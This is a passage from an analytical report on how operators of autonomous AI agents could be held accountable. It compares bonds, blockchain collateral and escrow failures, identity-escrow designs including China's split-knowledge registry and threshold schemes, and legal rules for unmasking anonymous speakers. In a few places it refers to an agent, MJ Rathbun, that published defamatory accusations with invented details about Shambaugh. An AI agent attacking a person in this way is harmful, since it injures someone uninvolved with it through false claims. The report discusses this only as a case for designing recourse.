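The correlation penalty would need changes too. If hundreds of operators use the same model and an update makes it misbehave, a penalty that grows with the number of failures would take the most from people who had little control over the cause. Counting only failures among one operator's own agents would be fairer, because an operator who runs 100 agents can test an update on a few first.

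### Lending to people known only by a key

A borrower known only by a cryptographic key can take the money and never repay it. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) explains that blockchain lenders have no system for judging creditworthiness and no tools for enforcing repayment, so most require borrowers to deposit more than they borrow. *Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) notes that a smart contract, unlike a bank, also cannot weigh informal information about a borrower.

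Major platforms typically let people borrow between 0% and 80% of the value of their collateral, according to *Decentralized Finance* (2023). To borrow $100, someone must deposit collateral worth $125 at 80%, or $200 at 50%. At 0%, the platform does not accept the asset as collateral. People accept these terms because they want cash without selling an asset they expect to rise in value, but such loans don't help someone who needs to borrow because they have no money.

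The extra collateral protects the lender while prices move. If its value falls too close to that of the debt, the platform lets outsiders repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. This safeguard failed some lenders when the investment scheme Stream Finance collapsed in November 2025. The lending programs valued Stream's token at a fixed rate, so its fall in price did not trigger any sales. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such failures, put the loss on the affected policies at more than $95,000. An agent registry can avoid most of this problem by holding bonds in the currency it pays claims in.

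A flash loan requires neither collateral nor the borrower's name. The borrower takes, uses and repays the money within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment is missing, the network cancels the whole transaction, as though the loan had never happened. Similarly, recourse for reversible actions needs no claims process, because the actions can be undone.

### Lenders that dropped the extra collateral

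A few lenders accept less collateral than they lend, and all of them rely instead on some investigation of the borrower. *zLend* (2026) describes three arrangements in which somebody who risks their own money judges the borrower using information that is not on the blockchain. The table lists some of each lender's best-known defaults.

| Lender | Who judges the borrower | A later default |
|---|---|---|
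| Goldfinch | Backers who investigate the borrower and take the first losses | Stratos, October 2023: about $7 million written down on a $20 million loan |
| Maple | Vetted professional managers who negotiate terms and take the first losses | Orthogonal Trading, December 2022: $36 million |
| TrueFi | Token holders who stake and vote on each loan | Blockwater, October 2022: about $3.4 million |

All three borrowers were companies with known names. The lenders could pursue them in ways that are impossible against a borrower known only by a key, but this did not prevent the losses. Maple accused Orthogonal of misrepresenting its finances after the exchange FTX failed, and later moved most of its business to loans with full collateral. These individual defaults happened during and after a severe slump, so they cannot be used to estimate a default rate. There seems to be no good comparison with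 unnamed borrowers on the same terms, because hardly anyone has been willing to lend to them.

A borrower may be able to prove creditworthiness without telling the lender their name. *Decentralized Finance* describes software that proves a borrower's credit score is above a threshold without disclosing the score. An agent's operator could use the same method to prove they can pay claims up to some amount, though a credit bureau would still have to know who they were.

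### Teams that left with the money

In a "rug pull", the developers of a new token attract investors and then disappear with the money. In the simplest version, they put the token into a liquidity pool, a shared fund where people can exchange it for an established currency. As investors buy the token, the pool fills with that currency, and the developers then withdraw the currency. *CRPWarner* (2024) lists three examples from June 2022: ElonMVP, BabyElon and StarMan, which cost investors $130,000, $180,000 and $196,000.

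Honest teams try to reassure investors by locking their share of the pool. They send the tokens that represent it to a program that holds them until a set date, or to an address that nobody controls. Like a bond, the lock keeps money out of the team's reach while others rely on it. But it does not stop insiders from selling their own large token holdings. *Comprehensive Analysis of Rug Pull Causes, Datasets, and Detection Tools in DeFi* (2024) attributes $60.6 million, or 35% of the losses it measured, to schemes of this kind, which exploit how the tokens were distributed. It also lists fake locks as a separate category.

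Insiders can also sell in ways that detection software misses. The LIBRA token was worth more than $5 billion within hours of its launch in February 2025 and then collapsed. *How To Cook The Fragmented Rug Pull?* (2025) found that insiders sold through four new wallets, each of which made only two to five medium-sized sales. Every sale was too small to trigger existing detectors, which rated the pool as normal for days. An operator could split misconduct among several agents in the same way, so a registry should add up small claims across all of an operator's agents.

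Some of the people involved with LIBRA were publicly known. Argentina's president had promoted it, and one of the organisers gave interviews about his role. Investors therefore had someone to sue, but the publicity did not stop the sales and probably attracted more buyers.

Code audits can also miss fraud. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026) found that most rug pulls on the Solana blockchain do not depend on malicious code. The developers freeze investors' tokens, withdraw the pool or inflate the price before selling, and many of them work in organised groups. The study advises investors not to rely only on locked pools or on developers' promises to give up their special powers, and recommends that platforms map the connections between the wallets that create tokens, fund pools and collect profits.

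Nobody seems to have measured whether audits, locks or known identities reduce the rate of rug pulls. Simply comparing projects with and without these safeguards would be misleading, since honest teams are more willing to give their names and pay for an audit. A good study would have to compare similar projects before and after a platform made one of the safeguards compulsory.

### Markets that stole the escrow

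Dark web markets, which mostly sell drugs and other illegal goods, have to create trust between people who cannot go to court, so they rely heavily on escrow. *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2020) describes how the buyer pays into an address that the market owns, and the market passes the money to the seller once the trade is finished. Every transaction observed in *Darknet Data Mining* (2021) required escrow.

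Escrow protects buyers from sellers, but it leaves the market's owners holding a growing amount of other people's money. In an exit scam, the owners close the site and keep the money. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) lists the reasons nine markets closed. Police shut two, the owners of two others closed them voluntarily, and five (Evolution, BlackBank, Andromeda, Middle Earth and Abraxas) ended in exit scams. Evolution's owners left in March 2015 with bitcoin worth about $12 million by contemporary estimates.

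Many markets also require a deposit from each new seller, called a vendor bond, and some waive it for sellers who can prove a good record elsewhere. Vendor bonds closely resemble a bond for a pseudonymous agent operator, but there appears to be no research on whether they reduce fraud. The market usually holds these deposits as well, so honest sellers can lose them in an exit scam.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that the closure of a market, by a police raid or an exit scam, reduces trading only temporarily. Users therefore cannot be counted on to punish a dishonest escrow holder by abandoning such markets. Some markets have reduced the temptation to steal by using addresses that release money only if at least two of the buyer, the seller and the market sign. The market can then settle a dispute but cannot take the money alone.

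### Mutual cover for smart-contract losses

Nexus Mutual, founded in 2019, covers people against losses from faulty smart contracts and some other failures. Its members supply the capital and share the risk. They must pass an identity check to join, so even this part of blockchain finance does not rely entirely on keys. According to Nexus Mutual's *Claims History*, its cover is discretionary, so members do not have the rights of ordinary policyholders. A committee reviews each claim and votes within 72 hours.

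Nexus Mutual's *Claims paid* page lists 218 claims decided by 13 October 2026. The mutual refused slightly more than half of them, mostly before it introduced its present system in March 2023. Since then, it has approved 33 of 40. Many early claims came from users testing the process, and some of these claims were for 99 cents. The mutual also refused all 18 claims about the lending system MakerDAO, 16 of them within four days of a market crash in March 2020. It covered faults in code at that time, but most of these claimants were borrowers who had lost money because prices fell.

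The count also overstates how many people went unpaid, because some claimants were refused at first and paid later. In March 2023, the mutual rejected a $1.12 million claim from Sherlock, another cover provider, then paid about $1.01 million on the same policy six days later. Nexus Mutual advertises on its website that it has paid "100% of valid claims", but this means little because the mutual decides which claims are valid.

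Nexus Mutual had paid more than $18.5 million in claims by August 2026. In October it approved two claims, worth $6.1 million together, over the fall of a token called Neutrl USD. In 2025 it had collected more than $5.5 million in premiums and paid only about $370,000 in claims, according to its publication *The Nexus Review*. One failure cost more than a full year's premiums, so judging the mutual's finances by 2025 alone would have been too optimistic. A fund for agent claims would face the same problem, especially if many of the agents used the same model.

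Cover also protects only those who buy it. When hackers took $197 million from the lending platform Euler in March 2023, the mutual paid its members about $2.4 million, a little over 1% of the loss. Shambaugh would not have had such a policy, since he had no dealings with the agent until it attacked him. Cover bought by potential victims also gives an agent's operator no reason to take care, because the operator loses nothing when the policy pays out.

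### What carries over to agents

A registry can copy Ethereum's slashing method for the small set of rules whose violation can be proved from signed messages. It should try to enlarge that set, for instance by requiring an agent to sign each offer and giving each item for sale a unique number. It needs a judge for everything else, and slashing's excellent record does not show how well a judged scheme will perform.

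Lending platforms can do without a borrower's name because they know the largest possible loss in advance and hold collateral worth more than that. The loss an autonomous agent can cause has no such limit unless somebody imposes one. A $500 bond can fully secure an agent that can only spend $400, but not one that can also publish anything, because the harm from what it publishes could exceed $500.

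The thefts are the strongest warning because they don't depend on any special feature of blockchains. Whoever holds the bonds has a reason to steal them, and that reason grows as more operators join. Operators can remain pseudonymous, but the custodian should be named, so a registry run by unnamed people should not have sole control of the money. Either a regulated institution should hold it, or its release should require signatures from several independent parties.

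Borrowers, validators and token developers are mostly trying to make a profit, so these systems don't show whether deposits would deter spiteful operators, who may not mind losing the money. A victim who wants more than a spiteful operator's deposit will need a way to find that operator.

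## Leaving the operator's name with a third party

If a third party holds the operator's name, a victim can find the operator without the name being public. Under identity escrow, the operator proves who they are when they register an agent, and everyone who deals with the agent afterwards sees only a pseudonym. The holder of the name is then the main danger to the operator, because it may leak the name, have it stolen or give it to a government that has no good reason to ask for it. The victim also faces a risk, since the name on file may belong to someone who never controlled the agent.

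### A platform's customer file

In the simplest arrangement, the platform where the agent works checks the operator's identity and keeps the name to itself. A victim with a court order needs to approach only one company. But that company holds the name, the account and a record of everything the agent did there, so one dishonest employee can expose any operator. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said a colleague had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents.

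Thieves can do similar damage. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a customer-service contractor's system and might have stolen photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. A platform needs an operator's name to answer a court, but it can delete the photograph of the operator's identity document after checking it.

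### Checks by model and hosting providers

The company that supplies the model or rents out the server also knows something about its customers, if only from how they pay. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. Many hosting companies have asked for little more than a working payment method. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, which suggests that these checks were not yet routine.

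A model provider's identity check covers an agent wherever it acts, including on a private blog, where no platform has a record of who the operator is. It does not cover someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer. Victims may also struggle to find the right provider, because a defamatory post does not show which model wrote it, and an operator may switch between several, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did.

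A provider's file can also reveal more than a platform's. It may include the operator's private instructions and any documents the agent read, so a thief could get those along with the operator's name.

### A different pseudonym for each service

A separate registry can hold the operator's name so that neither platforms nor providers need it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop on infrastructure for agents. Each agent registers with a third party, which links the agent to a responsible person and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to anyone who cannot consult the registry.

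A business dealing with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for details such as what the agent's owner has authorised it to do. A neutral third party can hold the more sensitive data and disclose it only through a legal process after the agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start such a scheme with existing standards, without a new law or government body.

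In identity systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different pseudonym for the same person. A registry can produce these pseudonyms by combining the operator's account number with the service's name and scrambling the result with a secret key. A forum might then know an operator as 7F3A while a shop knows them as C19E. Each can recognise the operator on a return visit, but they cannot match their records by pseudonym. A thief who copies the forum's files gets 7F3A and its posts. This method protects operators from the services but not from the registry, because anyone who has the registry's files and secret key, including a thief, can connect every pseudonym to a name.

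The registry also has to decide whether a pseudonym belongs to the agent or to the operator. If it belongs to the agent, an operator whose agent is banned can register another and return unrecognized. Assigning it to the operator lets the forum ban all of that person's agents at once without learning the person's identity. This also works better when people copy, split or merge agents, which Hadfield and colleagues identify as a particular difficulty for agent identifiers.

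Lin and colleagues' proposed Binding Agent ID system does not keep this separation. A user proves to an approved institution that they are a real person, then creates a pseudonymous identity record on a blockchain. Each of the user's agents has its own public record that points to the user's record. Anyone can therefore see which agents share an owner, and if one agent reveals who its owner is, people also learn who owns the others.

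### How China's system splits the name from the agent

In the Chinese national system that He and colleagues describe, one government agency knows the operator's name and another knows which agents the operator has. They call this "split-knowledge binding".

Suppose Li, a shopkeeper, wants to register a purchasing agent. She opens an application from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The application sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police. The ministry checks her face and legal identity, then sends the centre a reference number and confirmation that she is a real person. It always gives the centre the same number for Li but would give any other organisation a different one. The centre creates a digital identifier for her without learning her name.

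Li then installs the centre's connector software on her own computer. Her agent generates a key pair, and the centre records the public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent's operator is a verified person. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number. She can link more agents later without another face check. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address, but the registry holds nothing that connects the agents to Li.

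After this, each body has only part of the information:

| Body | What it can look up | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Li's name, from the reference number | That she has an agent |
| State Information Center | Li's agents, from the reference number | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Who is behind the agent |
| A shop the agent visits | The agent's address and its calls to the shop | Who is behind the agent |

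If the agent defrauds a supplier, the supplier can show a signed record of the call but cannot find out who Li is. To identify Li, a legal authority has to compel the centre to hand over the agent's reference number, and then compel the ministry to supply the matching name. Only that authority sees both the centre's record and the ministry's.

The system checks companies against the national register of organisations. For individuals, it relies on 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the ministry's rules for its identity service, which took effect on 15 July 2025. The rules provide for a code of letters and digits that corresponds to a person without showing their identity in plain text.

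The split protects Li well against a thief or a corrupt official at either agency. In 2022, a hacker offered to sell what they said were police records on a billion Chinese residents, taken from a database in Shanghai, and journalists confirmed that some were genuine. A similar theft from the ministry's identity service would reveal who had registered with it but not which agents they ran.

The people who wrote this account have a stake in the system. One is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The others work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the body that runs the register of organisations. They disclose these interests and concede many weaknesses, but outsiders cannot inspect the system to check their description.

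### What the split does not prevent

The barrier between the two agencies is institutional. No technical control blocks an improper request, and a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. He and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that identification takes two separate demands, each of which can leave a record.

Those records provide limited protection. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to see which agents' operators the state has identified, since whoever did so would also hold both halves. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body with the power to demand and compare the logs. As a more modest check, both agencies could publish monthly totals. If the ministry had resolved more of the centre's reference numbers than the centre had surrendered, something would be wrong, but matching totals would not show that the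 requests were justified.

The system does not notify people when a legal authority traces them. He and colleagues say that only the authority could notify them, because each agency handles just a reference number. But the ministry seems able to do it too, since it has to look up Li's name to answer the request and could write to her then or after the investigation ends. The lack of notice therefore looks more like a policy choice than a technical necessity, and it matters because people cannot challenge a disclosure they never learn about.

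The centre can also link all of Li's agents, since they share one reference number. Her shopping, travel and business agents form a single profile, and one disclosure from the ministry would attach her name to it. Giving each agent a separate number would prevent this, but would make it harder to block them all at once.

Services, by contrast, see no lasting identifier for Li herself. If a shop bans her agent, she can link another and return. The centre can block all her agents, but its procedures allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. A pairwise pseudonym for Li would serve the shop better, because the shop could then ban all her agents itself without learning her name.

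Registration was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, and no law prohibited unregistered agents. But services could still demand the credential, and if enough of them did, operators might have little choice but to register. The face check would then exclude people the software fails to recognise, which happens more often for some demographic groups than others.

### Whether the system has launched

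He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but by early December there seemed to be no public report of it. They had also promised a later version of their paper with figures on registrations, misuse and traces, and at least one candid account of a failure. That version does not seem to have appeared either. Some of the figures may never become public, because the government can withhold them. He and colleagues committed in advance not to treat a low number of traces as proof of deterrence, since it could mean that few people used the system.

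Several other Chinese identity schemes for agents did start in 2026, and it is easy to confuse them with this one:

- In June, China announced seven standards for connecting agents, which SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes as guidance documents. By late July, organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes under them, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the business news service Yicai.
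- In September, a government research institute extended the trial of its own agent identity network from Beijing to Xiamen, as the local newspaper Xiamen Daily reported in 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
- In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that identifies agents through domain names and digital certificates. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), an article on a technology site, lists its partners, and neither the police ministry nor the State Information Center is among them.
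- On 4 November, a conference in Wuzhen saw the release of a platform for registering and looking up agent identities. 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), from Science and Technology Daily, does not name its operator, so a connection with He and colleagues' system is possible but unconfirmed.

Registration may not stay voluntary everywhere. Ma (2026), in *The Agent's Architecture*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, writes that one of the seven standards, the one on identity codes, will later become mandatory. A mandatory standard would not by itself require anyone to use He and colleagues' system, but it would weaken the argument that operators can decline to register.

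### Requiring several parties to open a name

Cryptography can enforce a separation that China's system relies on procedure to maintain. In a group signature scheme, a registrar checks each operator and admits them to a group. Any member's agent can then sign on behalf of the group, and a service checks the signature with the group's public key. The service learns that some member signed, but not which one. Each signature also contains the signer's encrypted identity and a proof that this identity is genuine. Whoever holds the opening key can decrypt the identity.

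A single holder of that key could reveal every operator's name, so designers divide the key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The designers draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. If the rule requires three holders, a parabola replaces the line.

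In a well-designed threshold scheme, each holder applies its share of the key to a single encrypted name, and the combined results reveal only that name, without the holders ever reassembling the key. The holders can also prove that they decrypted the name correctly, which protects an innocent operator from being falsely identified.

Splitting the power to reveal an operator's name among several holders affects proper requests as well as improper ones. Suppose the holders act independently, and each has a 5% chance of giving in to an improper request and a 5% chance of being unavailable for a proper one.

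| Arrangement | Chance that an improper demand succeeds | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders, both required | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Five holders, any three required | 0.12% | 0.12% |

On these assumptions, three of five is better than both alternatives in both respects. But the calculation assumes that the five holders act independently. If one government can compel them all, the first figure in the last row means very little. He and colleagues make this point about threshold schemes, but concede that such schemes resist abuse better than their own. They chose the institutional split because the ministry's identity service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding it.

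The idea is much older than AI agents. Kilian and Petrank described identity escrow in 1998, and in 2006 Köpsell and colleagues designed a scheme for anonymous communication in which several parties had to cooperate to reveal a user's name, which only the police learned. He et al. cite both. With a basic group signature, a service cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same member, so it cannot recognise a repeat offender unless the scheme also gives each operator a pseudonym for each service.

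The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who knows the name | Who can expose the operator | What one breach reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's customer file | The platform | The platform or one of its staff | Names and everything their agents did there |
| Provider's identity check | The model or hosting company | The company or one of its staff | Names and the instructions or files that passed through |
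| Pairwise pseudonyms | The registry | The registry or one of its staff | At a service, pseudonyms that match nothing elsewhere; at the registry, every name and its pseudonyms |
| Split between two bodies | One body, which does not know the agents | Both bodies together, or an authority that can compel both | Names without agents, or agents without names |
| Threshold opening | The registrar that checked identities | Any group of key holders large enough to open a name | At a key holder, one useless share; at the registrar, a list of members |

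A small platform can reasonably start with an outside registry and pairwise pseudonyms, since few small platforms could manage a threshold scheme. A threshold scheme is worth the extra work when a leak could put operators in physical danger.

### The case against exceptional access

Computer security researchers have long opposed "exceptional access", a route that lets authorities into systems closed to everyone else. Abelson and colleagues made the case against it in reports in 1997 and 2015, the second called *Keys Under Doormats*. As He and colleagues summarise it, such a route creates a valuable target for attackers, adds complexity that can introduce new flaws, and sets a precedent that other governments will follow. He and colleagues claim that the two-agency split answers the first objection. They claim to answer the second only in part, and do not claim to answer the third.

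Their answer to the first objection is incomplete. An attacker who can send convincing requests can get a name without breaking into both databases. In 2021, hackers posing as police officers obtained customer data from Apple and Meta with forged emergency requests. The authority that makes the requests is also a target, because it builds up a file of the names it obtains.

Splitting a secret between government agencies has also failed to win trust. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen in. It planned to divide each chip's key between two federal agencies. Critics did not regard two parts of the same government as independent, and hardly anyone bought the chip. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze also found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

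Identity escrow is less dangerous than Clipper in one respect, because opening an escrowed record reveals a name, not the contents of private calls. But services may have kept signed records of the agent's activity for months. A single disclosure links the operator's name to all of them, including those unrelated to the complaint.

Authorities could also extend a tracing power created for serious fraud to minor infractions or routine surveillance. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical design removes this risk, and they recommend independent oversight, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics. A pseudonymous system can also coexist with compulsory naming, as China's earlier RealDID project did. Biometric Update's *China’s project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions* reports that the police ministry led the project while major Chinese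 social media platforms were adopting rules requiring their largest accounts to display real names.

### Whether accountability needs a legal person

He and colleagues argue that accountability has "legal force" only if an act can be reliably traced to a definite legal person. They compare such tracing with monitoring, reputation and safeguards. Someone can observe an anonymous agent's every action and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation warns other people but does not compensate the victim. Safeguards will miss some harmful actions, and the victims of those actions will need a remedy.

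The comparison leaves out bonds, which can give a victim an enforceable claim even when the wrongdoer hasn't been identified. A court can order the escrow holder, a named company, to pay the victim from the operator's bond. The law has long allowed something similar with ships. In many countries, a person with a claim against a ship can ask a court to seize and sell it, even if the owner never appears.

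A bond gives victims recourse only up to the amount posted. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of harm and its operator has posted $10,000. If the operator is a wealthy company, learning its name could be worth another $40,000 to the victim. If the operator is a person with $5,000 in reachable assets, the name is worth at most $5,000, less the cost of suing. For someone who lost $200, a bond is much more useful than a name, because no authority is likely to compel two government agencies to reveal the name over such a small claim.

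A name matters more when the victim wants the operator to give evidence, retract a false accusation or stop launching agents, because a bond provides only money. He and colleagues are therefore right about prison, court orders directed at a person and losses larger than the deposit, but their claim is too broad when it comes to compensation. Under their system, unlike with a bond, victims get nothing unless an authority decides to act, because they cannot trace the operator themselves. He and colleagues defend this on the grounds that companies could use any route open to victims to exploit operators' identities.

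### Straw operators

A straw operator is a real person whom someone else pays, coerces or impersonates to register an agent. Every check in the system can work correctly and still lead to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a market in such registrations, because real-name rules have produced markets in verified accounts before. Even biometric checks have not prevented such markets. In 2023, journalists reported that sellers were offering accounts verified by Worldcoin, which scans people's irises, for about $30.

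If a registry checks each person only once, hiring a straw is cheap. An operator who pays a straw $30 to register 1,000 agents spends three cents per agent. With a limit of 10 agents per person, the operator would need 100 straws, which would raise the total to $3,000. Requiring a new face check for each agent would make the straw come back 1,000 times, but it would also burden honest operators. A registry could reserve repeat checks for people who register unusually many agents or want permission to handle other people's money.

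Bonds are a useful supplement to registration. A straw who sells an identity for $30 is unlikely to have $3,334 for a deposit, so the real operator has to provide the money and could lose it. The payment may also give investigators a lead that the registration does not. Bonds are less effective when the agent needs only a small one.

The registry also needs to distinguish between kinds of straws, the people registered in place of the real operator. Someone who knowingly rented out their identity has accepted some responsibility for the agent, unlike a victim of coercion or identity theft. Public exposure after a trace could harm such a victim as badly as it would harm a guilty operator. The registry could reduce this danger by notifying people through a separately verified channel whenever someone links an agent to their identity. Whoever unseals the name should treat it as a lead to investigate,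 not as proof of who ran the agent.

### Operators who fear a government

Escrow with the state is a poor choice for the person whose agent translates banned news. He and colleagues agree that it suits operators who mainly fear exploitation by private companies, and only where courts genuinely restrain the tracing authority. They decline to say whether China meets that condition. If the state is the greater threat, they favour credentials that users hold themselves and reveal as they choose, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet.

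User-held credentials have the opposite weakness, since an operator accused of fraud can decline to reveal anything. They may also be less private than they appear. He and colleagues point out that under the wallet's current design, the issuer's signature on a credential looks the same each time the user shows it. If a service passed the signature back to the issuer, the issuer could see where the user had shown the credential. EU law forbids issuers from tracking users without permission, but the technology does not prevent it.

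Tracing an operator is harder across borders, because an agent can harm someone in a country whose courts have no power over the holder of the operator's name. Countries have no agreement yet to recognise each other's agent identities. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse to trace an operator for a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's standards. They predict that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries, as services stop accepting agents whose operators they have no hope of tracing.

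A registry can protect an operator from one government by keeping the name under another country's law. Moving the servers abroad may not be enough, because US law has let authorities demand data that American companies control, wherever they store it, since 2018. The holder's nationality therefore matters too. A threshold scheme with holders in several countries offers more protection, provided that no single country has enough holders to reveal a name. It also makes legitimate requests slower, since a victim may have to go through three legal systems. The victim would have little reason to do so for a claim that a bond could have paid in full.

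## When the name may be disclosed, and the record of domain registration

Whoever holds an operator's name needs a disclosure rule that sets out who may learn the name, what proof they need, who decides and how quickly. Courts have developed such rules for anonymous speakers, and legislators have written them for online sellers. The companies that sell internet domain names have the most experience applying such a rule. Since 2018 they have withheld millions of owners' names from the public and released some on request.

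### The choices in a disclosure rule

A registry could accept requests for an operator's name from people who say the agent harmed them, provided they prove who they are. Letting only the authorities ask, as in the Chinese system, does little for victims of small losses, while letting anyone ask would expose operators to stalkers and business rivals. The registry can also limit who receives the name, since a victim's lawyer or a court can often use it without telling the victim.

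The proof required should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the name is worth V to a victim with a valid claim, and revealing it on an invalid claim costs the operator H. If p is the chance that the claim is valid, disclosure does more good than harm on average when pV > (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (H + V).

If V is $5,000 and H is $20,000, the name should be disclosed only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be valid. If only a lawyer bound to secrecy learns the name, H might fall to $1,000, and a 17% chance would be enough. For the dissident whose agent translates banned news, H is so large that hardly any private claim could justify giving the name to the dissident's government.

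Letting the holder of the name decide requests for disclosure is quick and cheap. But an operator may sue a holder that wrongly reveals its name, while a victim whose request fails often cannot sue, so the holder has a reason to refuse. An independent adjudicator costs more but does not have that bias.

If the registry notifies operators of a request for their names before deciding it, they can point out a mistake, such as a stolen identity, or pay the claim in full and keep their names private. A dishonest operator could use the notice to delete logs or withdraw money. The registry can limit this by freezing the bond and asking services to preserve their records before it sends the notice. If the police show that the notice would ruin an investigation, the adjudicator can postpone the notice to a fixed date.

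The freeze has to happen within hours or days, but the decision whether to disclose the name can take longer. The rule also needs a penalty for misuse. Someone who obtains a name for a lawsuit and posts it online should lose a deposit or pay a fine, though neither penalty can undo the disclosure.

### Court tests for unmasking anonymous speakers

The best-known American test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Dendrite, a software company, wanted to identify people who had criticised it under pseudonyms on a Yahoo message board. The court ruled that a company seeking critics' names must try to notify them, for example by posting on the same board, and give them time to respond. The company must also specify the exact statements it objects to and produce evidence for each element of its claim. The judge then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity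 against the strength of the case and the need for the name. Dendrite failed because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman wanted to identify someone who had written online about his "character flaws" and mental decline. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice requirement but dropped the separate balancing step. It required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which is a request to end a case that has too little evidence for a trial. The court worried that people would file weak lawsuits just to learn a critic's name and then take revenge outside court. It did not require a public figure to show at this stage that the writer knew the statement was false, because a plaintiff cannot prove what an unknown writer was thinking. The councilman lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts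 as statements of fact.

Under either test, Shambaugh would have had a mixed case against the MJ Rathbun agent's operator. He could have given notice on the agent's blog and pointed to details the agent invented and presented as fact. The accusations of prejudice and insecurity look more like opinion, which is much harder to sue over. These tests exist to protect speech, so American courts have required less when record companies wanted to identify people who shared music illegally, and they would probably require less if an agent had stolen money.

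English law starts from the victim's need for information. In 1973 the House of Lords ordered the customs authorities to tell Norwich Pharmacal, which held a patent on a chemical, who was importing unlicensed supplies of it. Under the resulting rule, anyone who becomes mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to help the victim identify the wrongdoer. The victim must show an arguable wrong and a need for the order, and the court decides whether disclosure would be proportionate. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to the ticket site Viagogo, which had to name people who had resold rugby tickets above face value.

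A mere bystander does not have to help. A platform that carried an agent's harmful post would probably count as involved in the wrongdoing, but it is less certain that a registry that only stored the operator's name would. The registry's contract with operators should therefore state when the registry will disclose their names, so that victims do not have to rely on this rule.

English courts have also dealt with claimants who seek names in bulk. In 2012 a company called Golden Eye wanted the names of thousands of broadband customers whose connections had apparently been used to share pornographic films, and planned to demand £700 from each. Many might have paid out of embarrassment even if they had shared nothing. The High Court allowed disclosure for some of the films but supervised the wording of the letters to customers. An agent registry that receives hundreds of similar requests from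 one claimant should check for the same tactic.

All these routes require a court application, and in England the victim usually pays the holder's costs as well, so none of them suits a small claim.

### Laws that make sellers identify themselves

Marketplace laws specify in advance when a seller's identity must be disclosed. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers sellers who, within 12 months, make at least 200 sales of new goods totaling $5,000 or more. The marketplace must collect and verify their bank, tax and contact details, and suspend sellers who refuse to provide them. Once a seller's annual revenue on the site reaches $20,000, the marketplace must also show buyers the seller's name, address and contact details. People who sell from home can ask the marketplace to withhold their street address.

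The EU's Digital Services Act has no revenue threshold for sellers. Since February 2024, a marketplace must obtain a trader's contact details, payment account and proof of identity before the trader can sell to EU consumers. It must show consumers the trader's name and contact details, but not the identity document or bank account. Small marketplaces are exempt, and the rule does not cover private individuals who are not trading.

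| Rule | Who can get the name | What they must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dendrite* | Someone suing an anonymous speaker | Evidence for each element, and a need that outweighs anonymity | A court, after notice to the speaker |
| *Cahill* | Someone suing an anonymous speaker | Enough evidence to survive summary judgment | A court, after notice to the speaker |
| Norwich Pharmacal | The victim of an arguable wrong | A need for the name, and the holder's involvement in the wrong | A court |
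| INFORM | Buyers, if the seller is large enough | Nothing | The statute, in advance |
| Digital Services Act | Consumers | Nothing | The statute, in advance |

For agents, INFORM's lower tier is the more useful model, because the platform verifies sellers without showing their names to buyers. INFORM also bases the duty on how much business a seller does, so hobbyists can avoid it, but sales are a poor guide to other kinds of harm. The European law limits any pseudonymous scheme, because EU consumers must be told the name of a trader whose agent sells to them through a large marketplace.

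There seems to be no study of whether either law has reduced fraud, though in September 2025 the shopping site Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle US government allegations that it had broken the INFORM Act.

### From public records to redaction

For decades, a public directory called WHOIS listed the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of a domain name's owner. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to publish these details for generic endings such as .com and .org. Investigators and trademark owners relied on the directory, but so did spammers and stalkers.

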